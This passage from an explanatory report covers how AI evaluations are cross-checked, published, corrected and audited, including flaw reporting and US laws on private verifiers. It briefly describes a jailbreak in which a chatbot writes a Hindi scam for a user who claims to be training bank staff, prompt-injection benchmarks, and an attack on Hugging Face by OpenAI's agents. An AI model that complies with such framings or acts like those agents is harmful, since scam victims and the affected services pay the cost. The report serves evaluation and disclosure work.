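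People also disagreed with each other. On one set of 25 innocent tasks in English, the smaller model passed seven (28 per cent) according to Japan's chapter and three (12 per cent) according to Australia's. According to Japan's chapter, its model labels may not match those in the main report, but most of its other English figures for this model are the same as Australia's. Since there was only one English run, the difference probably comes from the scoring. Some tasks were ambiguous. For example, it was unclear whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. When people disagree about the right answer, a judge that disagrees with one of them isn't always wrong.

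### Who ran the models and who supplied the languages

To find out how the institutes divided the work, Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the network's ten members did in each of the three exercises. This gave 29 records rather than 30, because the United States took no part in the third exercise, although the institutes used the American centre's version of Cybench in it.

| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models |
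|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, United Kingdom | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Japan, United States | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France, South Korea, EU AI Office | 2 each | 0 | 1 each |
| Canada, Kenya | 2 each | 0 | 0 |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran its models and built the tools for analysing the results. Neither Canada nor Kenya has any documented model runs. Both translated prompts, scored answers and helped analyse the hacking tests, and Kenya also wrote ten of the fraud tasks. Canada is a rich country, so a lack of national wealth can't fully explain this division of work.

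The documents don't show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles. Canada may have offered its Telugu and Farsi speakers because nobody else had any, or it may have asked to run models and been turned down. Seven of the 29 records are also blank because the pilot's report doesn't name the members concerned, and Canada's entry for the third exercise lists its work on Farsi but not Telugu.

Adan and colleagues point out that the judges did worst in the languages of participants with the least control over the exercise, although they don't claim that one caused the other. But the judges also did badly in Hindi, which Singapore annotated, and no institute had more control over those tests than Singapore. A simpler explanation could be that the judge models were weak in those languages.

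An institute that only receives another's outputs can't check them by rerunning the model. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise.

### Checking in the open community

Anyone in the open community can rerun a public test without asking permission. Because reruns are voluntary, a surprising result may attract several within a week, while a dull one may never get any. The institutes can assign staff to the work and agree on the settings beforehand, whereas volunteers often choose their own settings. However, the institutes also decide which models to check and whether to name them, and in the third exercise they named none.

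Large exercises are also hard to organise. The third exercise's report names 70 contributors, which is more than most volunteer projects could bring together.

The institutes' hacking tests led to a small, well-documented correction of InterCode, a public test that other people had written. One task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". The institutes found the mistake by reading transcripts and concluded that it caused four of ten attempts at the task to fail. With ten attempts at each of the 79 tasks, four more successes would raise a model's overall score by only about half a percentage point. No particular published score was corrected, but anyone who published one using the same wording may have slightly underestimated what the model could do.

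### How to cross-check a result

Comparing average scores isn't enough, because two institutes that each pass a model on 70 of 100 tasks could still disagree about as many as 60 of them.

South Korea's annotators showed what a closer comparison can reveal. They compared 239 pairs of results for the same tasks in English and Korean. Both versions passed in 62 pairs and both failed in 118. In 50 pairs only the English version passed, and in nine only the Korean one did. The averages, 47 and 30 per cent, show that there is a gap. The pairs also show which 59 cases someone needs to read to find out why. Two institutes that have tested the same model can compare their results in the same way:

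1. **Agree the settings.** Write down the exact model version, the tasks, the harness, the temperature and other sampling settings, the token limit and the number of attempts. Decide what counts as a pass on ambiguous tasks and how to count runs that nobody can assess. Then try a few tasks to make sure that an agent can complete them.
2. **Run the test separately.** Each team should use its own machines and its own annotators, and run every task several times. Neither should see the other's scores until both have finished. If the model is a public chatbot, they should test it on the same days, in case the developer updates it.
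3. **Compare the results item by item.** Match tasks by their full text, since numbering can change. Count the tasks that only the first team passed and those that only the second team passed, because a lopsided split suggests a systematic cause.
4. **Explain each difference.** The teams can swap answers and score each other's. If they now agree, the answers themselves differed, and each team should rerun those tasks to see whether chance or the set-up is responsible. If they still disagree about the same answer, the problem is in the scoring. They should also look for broken tools, wrong file names and bad translations.
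5. **Publish both results.** Give each team's scores separately instead of merging them into one average, and list any differences that nobody could explain. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting the developer correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and stating the conditions under which a finding holds. The teams should do this for the joint report too, and name the model unless there is a good reason not to.

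## Publishing results and reporting flaws

After a test, an evaluator has to decide what to publish, when to publish it, who may read it, and who can object beforehand. For example, a tester who finds that a chatbot complied with 14 of 200 requests for help with fraud could publish only the 7 per cent rate, or add the model's name, her settings, the requests and the 14 harmful answers. If she publishes before the developer has fixed the problem, criminals can exploit it, but if she waits a year, customers will use the chatbot without a warning in the meantime. If she shows the developer a draft, she needs to settle in advance whether the company can correct factual errors, remove confidential details or stop publication.

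### Reasons for holding back

The 14 answers contain usable advice on fraud, so she has good reason to withhold them. A criminal would learn much less from the failure rate, though it might help him choose which chatbot to try. A developer or a ministry can abuse this reason for withholding results by calling a result dangerous when it is only embarrassing. A useful test is whether a reader would learn how to do harm or only that the model can be made to help.

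Claims of trade secrecy are harder for outsiders to judge. Explaining why a model misbehaves may also reveal how the company trained it, which competitors would like to know. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study of its AI research show how much information readers can lose when a company withholds such details.

Evaluators keep questions secret so that developers can't train on them, but an evaluator could give the same reason for hiding bad questions. Evaluators can reduce this suspicion by publishing questions they no longer use.

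When a report leaves material out, readers can't tell whether the omission is justified or just convenient, so the evaluator should state what kind of material is missing, who asked for its removal and whether the omission affects the conclusions. SecureBio says it does this under the AEF-1 standard.

### How much the institutes publish

Edwards reported that the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. There seems to be no official count of how many it has published, but at least four were public by then, covering Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking. Even if the centre had published ten others, about two-thirds would have remained private.

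A publication rate for Britain's AISI is harder to estimate because the available figures count different things, such as systems studied, website posts and detailed evaluations. Dividing one by another would not give a meaningful rate. Many posts describe methods or research, and one post can cover several models. Its 2026 posts include evaluations of at least three named models: GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3.

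AISI also publishes trend reports, which combine results from many models. A minister can use them to see how quickly AI systems are getting better at hacking, but they often don't help a buyer choose between two products. Results that don't name the models have the same problem. In the public contest that AISI supported, about 3.4 per cent of attacks on 22 anonymous models succeeded. If each model faced the same number of attacks, that average could mean that all 22 were equally resistant, or that 11 failed 1 per cent of the time and the other 11 failed 5.8 per cent of the time.

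Anonymity probably helps an institute get access to unreleased models, because a company has less to lose from sharing one if it won't be named alongside a bad result. That argument is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the institutes withheld the names of those models too in their third joint exercise.

### The American halt on publication

The American centre has since become more secretive. By 11 May 2026 the announcement of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

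In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented a new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, attributes this to unnamed people and names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials. The centre continued to test models internally.

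Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* explains that the order called for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. The government has kept the framework private too. Semafor reported that officials told a handful of technology firms in August that they would not publish it, and that people in the industry worried that firms without a briefing would not know enough to take part. Groups on the left and right asked for its release in September, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them,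 despite a September agreement between the two sides.

The halt was supposed to last only while officials implemented the order, but the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking why since August. The evidence that the centre stopped publishing is therefore good, but the account of who ordered it to stop relies on unnamed sources. The centre's partners can still announce some joint work, as Scale AI did with its chemistry benchmark in October.

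A buyer shouldn't treat the centre's silence about a model as a good sign. The centre may not have tested the model, or it may have found a serious weakness and told only the developer.

Readers of either institute's reports usually can't tell whether the developer saw a full draft or asked for changes before publication. Developers do receive some findings privately, since OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that AISI found in GPT-5 before releasing it. Both institutes could clarify the developer's role with one sentence in each report.

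### What evaluators inside the companies may publish

Evaluators who work inside a company see more secrets, so the company has more reason to control what they publish. When Dario Amodei promised to let evaluators into Anthropic, he wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

The companies were less generous in negotiations, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published on 13 October. Two unnamed people with knowledge of the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

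The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to their rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. An employee who knows a colleague is watching may be less willing to mention a problem. A ban on working at two companies would seriously limit small non-profits if it covered whole organisations. METR has since made agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban can't apply to METR as a whole.

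Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of a report. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

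These replies deny part of the story but confirm that Anthropic wanted approval rights over newcomers. Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. How much power this gives a company depends on who decides what is confidential. Anthropic later agreed to terms that follow the distinction it described, giving METR more freedom than Accenture's Faculty.

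A company can influence a report even without a veto. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps. It then redacted non-public information from their report.

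The investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also admitted worrying that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and said this had affected what they wrote and removed. This admission makes the report more useful, because readers can allow for a possible bias that most evaluators would never mention. A government institute that depends on voluntary access has the same reason to soften its criticism.

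### One record in Every Eval Ever

Community projects publish many results, but often without enough detail to interpret them. Every Eval Ever, the shared collection that Batzner and colleagues describe, is meant to solve this with a standard record for each test run. The table shows how a record of the fraud test might look.

| Part of the record | What it contains | Invented entry for the fraud test |
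|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, their relation to the developer, and whether the result comes from a run or a document | The tester's own run |
| Model | Developer, model name and the service or software that ran it | "ExampleAI/chat-2", through the developer's own service |
| Settings | Temperature, length limits and similar choices | Temperature 0.7, up to 1,000 tokens per answer |
| Results | What the score measures, its range, whether higher or lower is better, and the uncertainty | Compliance rate of 0.07, lower is better, standard error 0.018 |
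| Individual answers | An optional file of questions, answers and scores | Omitted, because 14 answers contain advice on fraud |

When software combines thousands of results, the record of whether a higher or lower score is better matters. Without it, a program might rank this chatbot below one that helped with 30 per cent of the requests. If the tester includes the file of answers, the record can store a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. A reader can recalculate the code to check that nobody has changed the file.

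The format requires the record's creation date but not the date of the test. The test date may be more important for a chatbot that the developer updates every few weeks.

Software converts the logs from Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's harness, so contributors don't have to fill in everything by hand. An automatic check then looks for missing required fields and wrong formats, but it doesn't verify that scores are correct.

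The project accepts incomplete records because requiring complete ones would exclude most existing results. The table gives the average share of records with each field filled in, weighting all 31 source formats equally.

| Field | Share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source or dataset | 96% |
| What the score measures | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
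| Inference platform (the service that ran the model) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum length of an answer | 23% |
| Number of parameters in the model | 3% |

Reporting looks worse when each result is counted equally, with the inference platform missing or unknown for 98 per cent of results. This seems to be mainly because about 71 per cent of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and papers rarely give such details in a form that software can read. The rerun of HELM showed that the platform can change a score completely.

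Even a field that is always filled in can mislead readers if its entries are spelled inconsistently. The project's list of its most-tested models has 610 results for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and another 604 for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". Anyone who searched for only one spelling would miss about half the model's results.

### Correcting a record without deleting it

Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody can edit it. If it contains an error, they keep the original and add an explicit correction or retraction. Suppose the fraud tester finds that her automated judge missed six harmful answers, so the true rate is 10 per cent rather than 7 per cent. The correction lets a company that relied on the original figure see what that figure was and why it was wrong. If she replaced the number instead, the company might think it had miscopied the figure.

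Two conflicting results can both be valid. The collection keeps two different MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B because they came from different harnesses. Readers then have to decide which results are duplicates and which are separate tests. Anyone who downloaded the data before a correction also needs to check for updates.

Government reports would also benefit from a public list of corrections. Such a list could, for example, clear up the confusion between two models in the institutes' report on agents.

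### What a flaw report contains

A score measures how often something goes wrong, while a flaw report gives a developer enough information to fix it. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow a system to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, even if nobody has been harmed yet. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation.

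Researchers compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that people could easily choose the wrong one. Some forms accepted only security vulnerabilities, and others accepted only incidents. OpenAI's form on the Bugcrowd platform had 7 fields and one from MITRE, an American research organisation, had 53. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know which forms existed.

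The researchers built FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting any kind of flaw. Early questions classify the problem, and the answers determine which others appear. Six fields are required, and a full report has 17 to 30 fields. Developers told the researchers that to find the cause of a flaw, they needed the model's version as well as its name. They also needed to know whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, and where the user was, because laws differ by location.

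The reporter can download the finished report and send it herself, or ask FLARE-AI to send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. FLARE-AI's designers worked with organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, MITRE and CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to security flaws.

FLARE-AI differs from ordinary software vulnerability reporting in several ways:

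- **Subject:** A vulnerability report usually concerns a weakness that an attacker could exploit. An AI flaw may need no attacker, as when a chatbot gives worse advice in Urdu.
- **Evidence:** A software bug often appears every time someone follows the same steps. A model may fail on one try in 20, so a good report also says how many times the reporter tried.
- **Recipients:** The same prompt may get past the safeguards of several companies' models, and companies don't normally pass reports on to each other.
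- **Fix:** A software patch can remove a fault completely. Retraining a model or adding a filter may only make the failure less common.
- **Illegal material:** Possessing a sexual image of a child can be a crime even for someone who wants to report it. FLARE-AI explains how to handle such cases, as only one of the other 12 systems did.

Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, nine of them from AI companies. Security researchers and red-teamers also tried the form on real flaws they had found earlier. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail, so the team made few fields compulsory. These trials are reasonable evidence that experts can use the form, but they don't show that an ordinary customer could complete it or that companies will fix flaws faster.

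### One flaw from discovery to fix

Leila, an invented volunteer at a consumer advice charity, notices that a chatbot will write a parcel-delivery scam in Hindi if the user claims to be training bank staff. Here is how her report might proceed:

1. **She measures the problem.** Leila writes 200 versions of the request, and the chatbot complies with 70, or 35 per cent. It complies with only two of their English translations. A shopping app's assistant, built on another company's model, complies with 40 of the Hindi requests.
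2. **She reports it.** She classifies it as a flaw, since she knows of no victims. She gives the versions, dates and products, and attaches 50 of her requests, 18 of which worked on the chatbot. She keeps the other 150 to check the fix. FLARE-AI sends the report to both developers and a coordinator.
3. **The companies look for the cause.** The chatbot's developer finds that it trained its fraud filter almost entirely on English. The other developer sees from the report that the problem appeared in the shopping app, and contacts the company that runs it.
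4. **The developer changes the filter.** None of Leila's 50 attached requests works any more.
5. **She tests the fix.** Of the 150 requests she kept, 52 had worked before the change and nine still do. The failure rate on these has dropped from 35 to 6 per cent. The zero was too flattering, perhaps because the developer had used the 50 requests to train the filter. It might have found the others in its logs too, so some completely new requests would be a better check.
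6. **She publishes.** After a delay that she agreed with both companies in advance, Leila gives the products, dates and rates but not the requests. She says that the chatbot's flaw is less common but still there, and that the shopping app has not replied.

An institute's private warning can work just as well as a published one for the company that receives it. But if the institute tells only that company, other developers may leave the same weakness in their own models.

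### Who would see what under tiered publication

Kalkar and colleagues propose giving different readers different amounts of information about each evaluation. They designed the plan for independent verification organisations, but other evaluators could use it too.

| Reader | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| The company, and the body that approves and oversees the evaluators | The full report and record, including confidential material. A regulator or court would also get these if the company has to correct something. |
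| People resolving a dispute | The parts that concern the dispute |
| A developer, and a business using its model | Findings about their own system, without the other's secrets |
| Standards bodies, certifiers and policymakers | Anonymous findings combined from many evaluations |
| The public | A statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits |

A company could respond to the final findings by fixing a problem or disputing the evidence. Evaluators would test any fix and check that it hadn't caused new problems. A separate panel of experts would examine technical disputes. A company couldn't pass by withholding evidence, because the evaluators could report that they had too little to reach a conclusion.

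The public gets the least detail about evaluation results, and this matters more for some risks than others. Suppose an evaluation finds that a hiring tool rejects 30 per cent of qualified men and 38 per cent of qualified women. The employer and the overseer would see both figures, but a rejected applicant might read only that the tool "met most requirements, with limitations in fairness". She needs the figures to decide whether to complain, and publishing them wouldn't help anyone commit a crime.

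The plan would still improve on current American practice in one important way, because every evaluation would produce a public statement. People would at least know that the evaluation had happened and what it covered. The American centre has given the total number of its evaluations but has not listed them.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to a company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. A redacted report is usually better than a short statement because someone has to justify each removal, whereas omissions from a statement can go unnoticed. The best arrangement would require a public report for every evaluation, with only the parts the overseer agrees to withhold removed. A report on biological weapons might then be mostly redacted, while one on hiring would include the rejection rates. Nobody has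 tested such a system, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how much protection company secrets need.

### A checklist for reading a published result

1. **Which model?** Look for the exact version, the service that ran it and the date of the test. A result for an anonymous model can't support a decision to buy a particular one.
2. **What does the number count?** Find the number of attempts as well as the percentage, and check what counted as a failure and whether a higher score is better.
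3. **Which settings are missing?** Treat a missing temperature, length limit or harness as unknown, not as the usual setting.
4. **Can anyone inspect the answers?** If they are private, see whether an independent reviewer has read a sample that she chose herself.
5. **What did the evaluators leave out?** The report should say what kind of material is missing, who wanted it removed and whether the conclusions depend on it.
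6. **Did the developer influence the draft?** Look for changes of tone and emphasis as well as cuts.
7. **How many other tests did the same body run?** One good result means less if the evaluators chose it from 40 and kept the rest private.
8. **Has anything changed since?** Search for corrections, newer versions of the model and retests of any fix. If the developer tested its own fix, ask whether it used new questions.

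## Deciding who should run a test and how far to trust it

Whoever commissions a test must choose the tester before seeing any results. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looks for guidance in nine audit regimes from other industries, eight of them American and one covering large online platforms in the EU.

An audit can be divided into three jobs: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. One body can do all three, or several can share them. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in every job. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

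### The three-step logic

The first step is to ask how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if people outside the company could be seriously harmed, the risk is uncertain, the company's claims are expensive to check, or the information involved is sensitive. A critical audit needs an independent auditor, which Stein and colleagues take to mean a public body or someone it appoints.

The next step is to ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. This question matters most when the audit is less critical or there are many audits to do. For example, a regulator can't inspect every new radio device. The last step is to match each job to an auditor with the right characteristics.

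Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors: the four above, plus market concentration, public attention and the rarity of the skills. For most of the industries, they also recorded how easily the public body can get information from companies.

| Regime | Average score | Public body's access to information |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | On demand |
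| Aviation | 2.43 | On demand |
| Medical devices and software | 2.29 | On demand |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | Not given |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | Not given |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | If it suspects a problem |
| Financial securities | 1.50 | Limited |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | If it suspects a problem |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Limited |
| Advanced AI | 1.70 to 2.86 | Undecided |

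The pattern is clear, although some of the measures behind it are crude. Public attention, for instance, is measured by the number of results on Google News. The range for AI is also very wide, from just above financial securities to above nuclear cybersecurity. The scores therefore aren't enough to decide which industry AI should copy, because that depends on how dangerous AI is, and people disagree about that.

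Stein and colleagues recommend dividing AI evaluation between public bodies and private evaluators by type of test. Public bodies should take a direct part in testing for critical risks when the tests involve sensitive information and need more than black-box access. Private evaluators could run benchmarks through an ordinary interface, and audit a company's risk management and most of its security. A public body would accredit these evaluators and penalise poor work.

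This scheme has no separate category for universities and civil society groups. Stein and colleagues suggest that these groups could count as publicly appointed auditors, so a community group would get the most sensitive work only if a government appointed it.

Stein and colleagues estimate that the public body would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States. They scaled other regulators' staff to the size of the American AI industry in 2024. Aviation's 1,800 auditing staff became 600 to 900, nuclear cybersecurity's 40 became 1,250 to 2,000, and the same method gave only 100 to 200 for medical devices. They call the estimates rough, and the results vary widely depending on which regulator is used. The aviation and nuclear cybersecurity estimates are several times the 100 or so technical staff that AISI had in 2025.

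### Weaknesses in the argument

The study describes how regimes divide the work but doesn't measure whether they prevent harm. It assumes that a regime works well when its auditors suit the conditions in the industry.

A low score in the table doesn't mean that private auditors do the job well, or that little harm follows when they don't. The market for financial securities, for example, scores low. Kalkar and colleagues recount how banks paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could try another, and securities backed by risky mortgages ended up with the highest ratings.

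Regimes with more public involvement fail too. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The argument also assumes that the public body is competent and free of political pressure. The American centre has deep access and technical staff, but officials told it to stop publishing its assessments, so the public gains little from whatever independence it has. AISI let agents reach the live internet in July 2026, which shows that a public body can also mishandle a dangerous test.

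Brundage and colleagues would rely more on private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, even for work that needs confidential information. They don't want AI safety to depend entirely on governments having enough expertise and moving fast enough. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the market, and the government would approve its standards. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from this. But METR's work inside Anthropic supports their view that a non-profit can handle deep access, at least while the company allows it.

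People who judge test results have no agreed method for turning them into an estimate of risk, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the probability of each, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system because people use it in so many ways. The EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk, but doesn't define them.

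Suppose an institute finds that a model answers 80 of 100 questions about pathogens correctly, and concludes that the risk is high. The score is a measurement, but the conclusion is a judgement that also depends on how many people would misuse the answers and what else they would need to cause harm. Whoever commissions the test should ask for the measurement and the judgement separately, so that others can accept one and dispute the other.

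### Three tests and who should run them

Despite these weaknesses, the three steps are a useful way to plan a particular test. The table applies them to three.

| | Biological misuse, safeguards removed | Harmful answers in Kiswahili | Rerun of a public prompt-injection benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| How critical? | Very | Moderately | Not very |
| Who develops it? | A government institute with appointed specialists | Evaluators from East Africa | Its original authors, with a few new attacks from whoever reruns it |
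| Who collects the evidence? | The institute, on secure systems | The same evaluators, through the public interface | Any competent group, in a sandbox |
| Who judges it? | The institute, with a check by a second one | Two Kiswahili speakers for each answer, with a public body checking a sample | The rerun group, which publishes its logs |

**Biological misuse.** This test is critical on all four counts. A mistake could contribute to many deaths, nobody knows how much a model would help an attacker, few people have the expertise to check, and the test questions are dangerous. Few organisations have the clearances and secure systems to run it. A government institute should lead, and it can appoint a specialist non-profit such as SecureBio for expertise it lacks. The developer has to supply the model without its safeguards but shouldn't judge the result.

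A public body now looks less likely to keep up with this work than Stein and colleagues believed. They thought one might because so few companies build leading models. But Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading company's releases at about two months, so five companies would release about 30 models a year. AISI's most thorough expert tests take several weeks each, so an institute would need several teams or have to choose which models to test in depth.

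The commissioner also needs to plan for political interference. The appointed non-profit's contract should let it say publicly that the test took place and whether the developer has fixed any serious weakness, even if ministers stop the institute from publishing.

When a test looks for harmful answers in Kiswahili, the likely harm is to individual users, and most of the prompts and answers aren't secret. Under the recommendations for AI, this is a black-box test that private evaluators can run. But the commissioner has to find people who understand the language and the local scams, insults and laws. Stein and colleagues measure how specialised a skill is by what people with that skill earn, so their method would probably underrate the skill needed here. An experienced security analyst may earn far more than a Kiswahili annotator without being able to do the annotator's job.

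Evaluators in East Africa should write the prompts and decide what counts as harm. They should also read the answers themselves, because automated judges did badly in Kiswahili in the institutes' joint test of agents. If two people each spend three minutes on every answer, 400 answers will take 40 hours of work in total. Most commissioners can afford this and should pay the evaluators in money rather than in a developer's credits. Kenya's AI Safety Institute could then check a sample.

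The prompt-injection benchmark tests AI agents with attacks that hide instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. The attacks are already public, rerunning the benchmark costs little, and the agent needs only invented data and a sealed sandbox. A student group could therefore run it as well as an institute, which has more urgent work.

The group should add some attacks of its own, since the developer may have trained the model to resist the published ones. If a new attack works on a product with many users, criminals could use it straight away, so the group should stop publishing its logs as it goes, report the flaw privately and ask an institute or a coordinator for help.

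### The laws on private verifiers

American lawmakers are building a system in which government sets the rules and private bodies do the testing. Kalkar and colleagues list the measures and their status as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers must have yearly audits of catastrophic risk from 2028, by auditors who are financially independent of frontier companies |
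| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Auditors can apply for state designation as independent verification organisations |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | The state can choose up to five verifiers for a pilot, and verified companies can use the result as evidence in civil cases |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | A state commission will study whether such verifiers would be useful |
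| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Verifiers could apply for a voluntary licence |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Verifiers licensed by the American centre would audit frontier models twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department would assess very large developers every six months |

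Of these, only the Illinois law already requires developers to be audited. The federal discussion draft would override some state laws on AI, and its final wording would determine whether the Illinois audit requirement survives. The draft would also let verifiers be sued only for wilful misconduct, so people who relied on a careless audit would have little chance of compensation.

Under the same draft, the American centre would both license private evaluators and test models itself. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a licensing body shouldn't run evaluations, because it would have a conflict of interest. Officials who can stop the centre from publishing could also pressure it over who gets a licence.

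California's law gives developers less protection in lawsuits than its sponsors first proposed. Under an early version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813*, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing over an injury or damage proved otherwise. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This gives developers less reason to look for a lenient verifier, but also less reason to hire any verifier.

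The law takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, but most of the system doesn't exist yet. The governor issued an order on 18 September to speed it up. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the state must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027. It gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the date the auditors' register opens. From January 2029, unregistered auditors will be breaking the law. The state agency had until 16 November 2026 to advise the governor on placing verifiers inside frontier companies.

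Another new Californian law, SB 1119, does require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Compulsory audits for everyday risks are rare.

### Where community evaluators fit

SB 813 allows universities and non-profits to act as auditors, so a community group could apply for designation. Anyone who audits a company's controls for compliance with state law on behalf of another party must register. So a university that a company hires to check its compliance needs to register, but a volunteer who reruns a public benchmark on her own initiative doesn't.

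Registered auditors must have written procedures and keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They can't assign someone to audit anything that person was responsible for at the company in the previous 12 months. These rules are reasonable, but a volunteer project with a two-year grant would struggle to promise to keep records for ten years.

Such a group could instead contribute a skill to someone else's audit. Kalkar and colleagues suggest allowing consortia and specialist subcontractors, with one lead organisation accountable for the work. A registered firm could, for example, hire Kiswahili speakers to test a chatbot. Community groups can also supply the methods, because applicants for Californian designation must list the benchmarks they plan to use. Stein and colleagues recommend developing tests on open models and then transferring them to closed ones, which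 suits groups that can't access unreleased models.

SB 813 gives a researcher who tests without an invitation no right of access, and it doesn't stop a developer from closing her account. Official designations could even make her position worse if buyers and courts start to ignore findings from anyone without one. That would be a mistake, because an organisation can meet the state's criteria and still get a particular finding wrong. A tester who has no designation but keeps good logs may offer stronger evidence than a designated organisation that keeps none.

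### Paying verifiers from a levy

California lets a company pay the verifier that assesses it, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But the company can still choose a verifier with a reputation for leniency and hire it again the next year.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory levy to break this link. It would work like this:

1. The law requires companies to pay a fee in advance, based on how much evaluation work their systems are likely to need.
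2. A separately governed administrator puts the money into a common fund. Neither companies nor verifiers have a role in running it.
3. Verifiers bid for each job with a plan of the test. A committee with fixed terms and conflict rules oversees the choice. The company can object to a verifier that has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick another.
4. The fund pays for completed stages of the work. A verifier earns no more for a good result, or for finding more failures.

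Other industries already use parts of this system. American public companies pay fees that support the body overseeing their auditors, and drug makers have paid for government reviews of their products since 1992. By contrast, Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The trust keeps Meta out of the board's daily spending, but the board still relies on Meta to replenish the trust.

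The fund would keep a reserve for replications and retests, which neither the companies nor the original verifiers could block. If a levy raised $20 million a year and 10 per cent went into the reserve, that $2 million would cover the computing costs of 50 comparisons like the one between two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, at about $40,000 each. Another part of the fund would go to shared methods and new evaluators, and could support public tools such as Inspect Evals.

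A levy needs to be a legal duty, because a company could avoid a voluntary scheme's fees by not joining. Even with a levy, a developer that paid 40 per cent of the fund could put pressure on every verifier by lobbying over next year's fee. Setting the fee by a published formula would reduce this influence, but politicians could still change the formula. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing verifiers may need protection from political shifts and from limits on government salaries, so it might be better outside government.

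### Weighing two conflicting findings

Well-chosen testers can still contradict each other. A tester with deeper access may still depend on the developer's honesty, so its results aren't necessarily more reliable. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. The first describes the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

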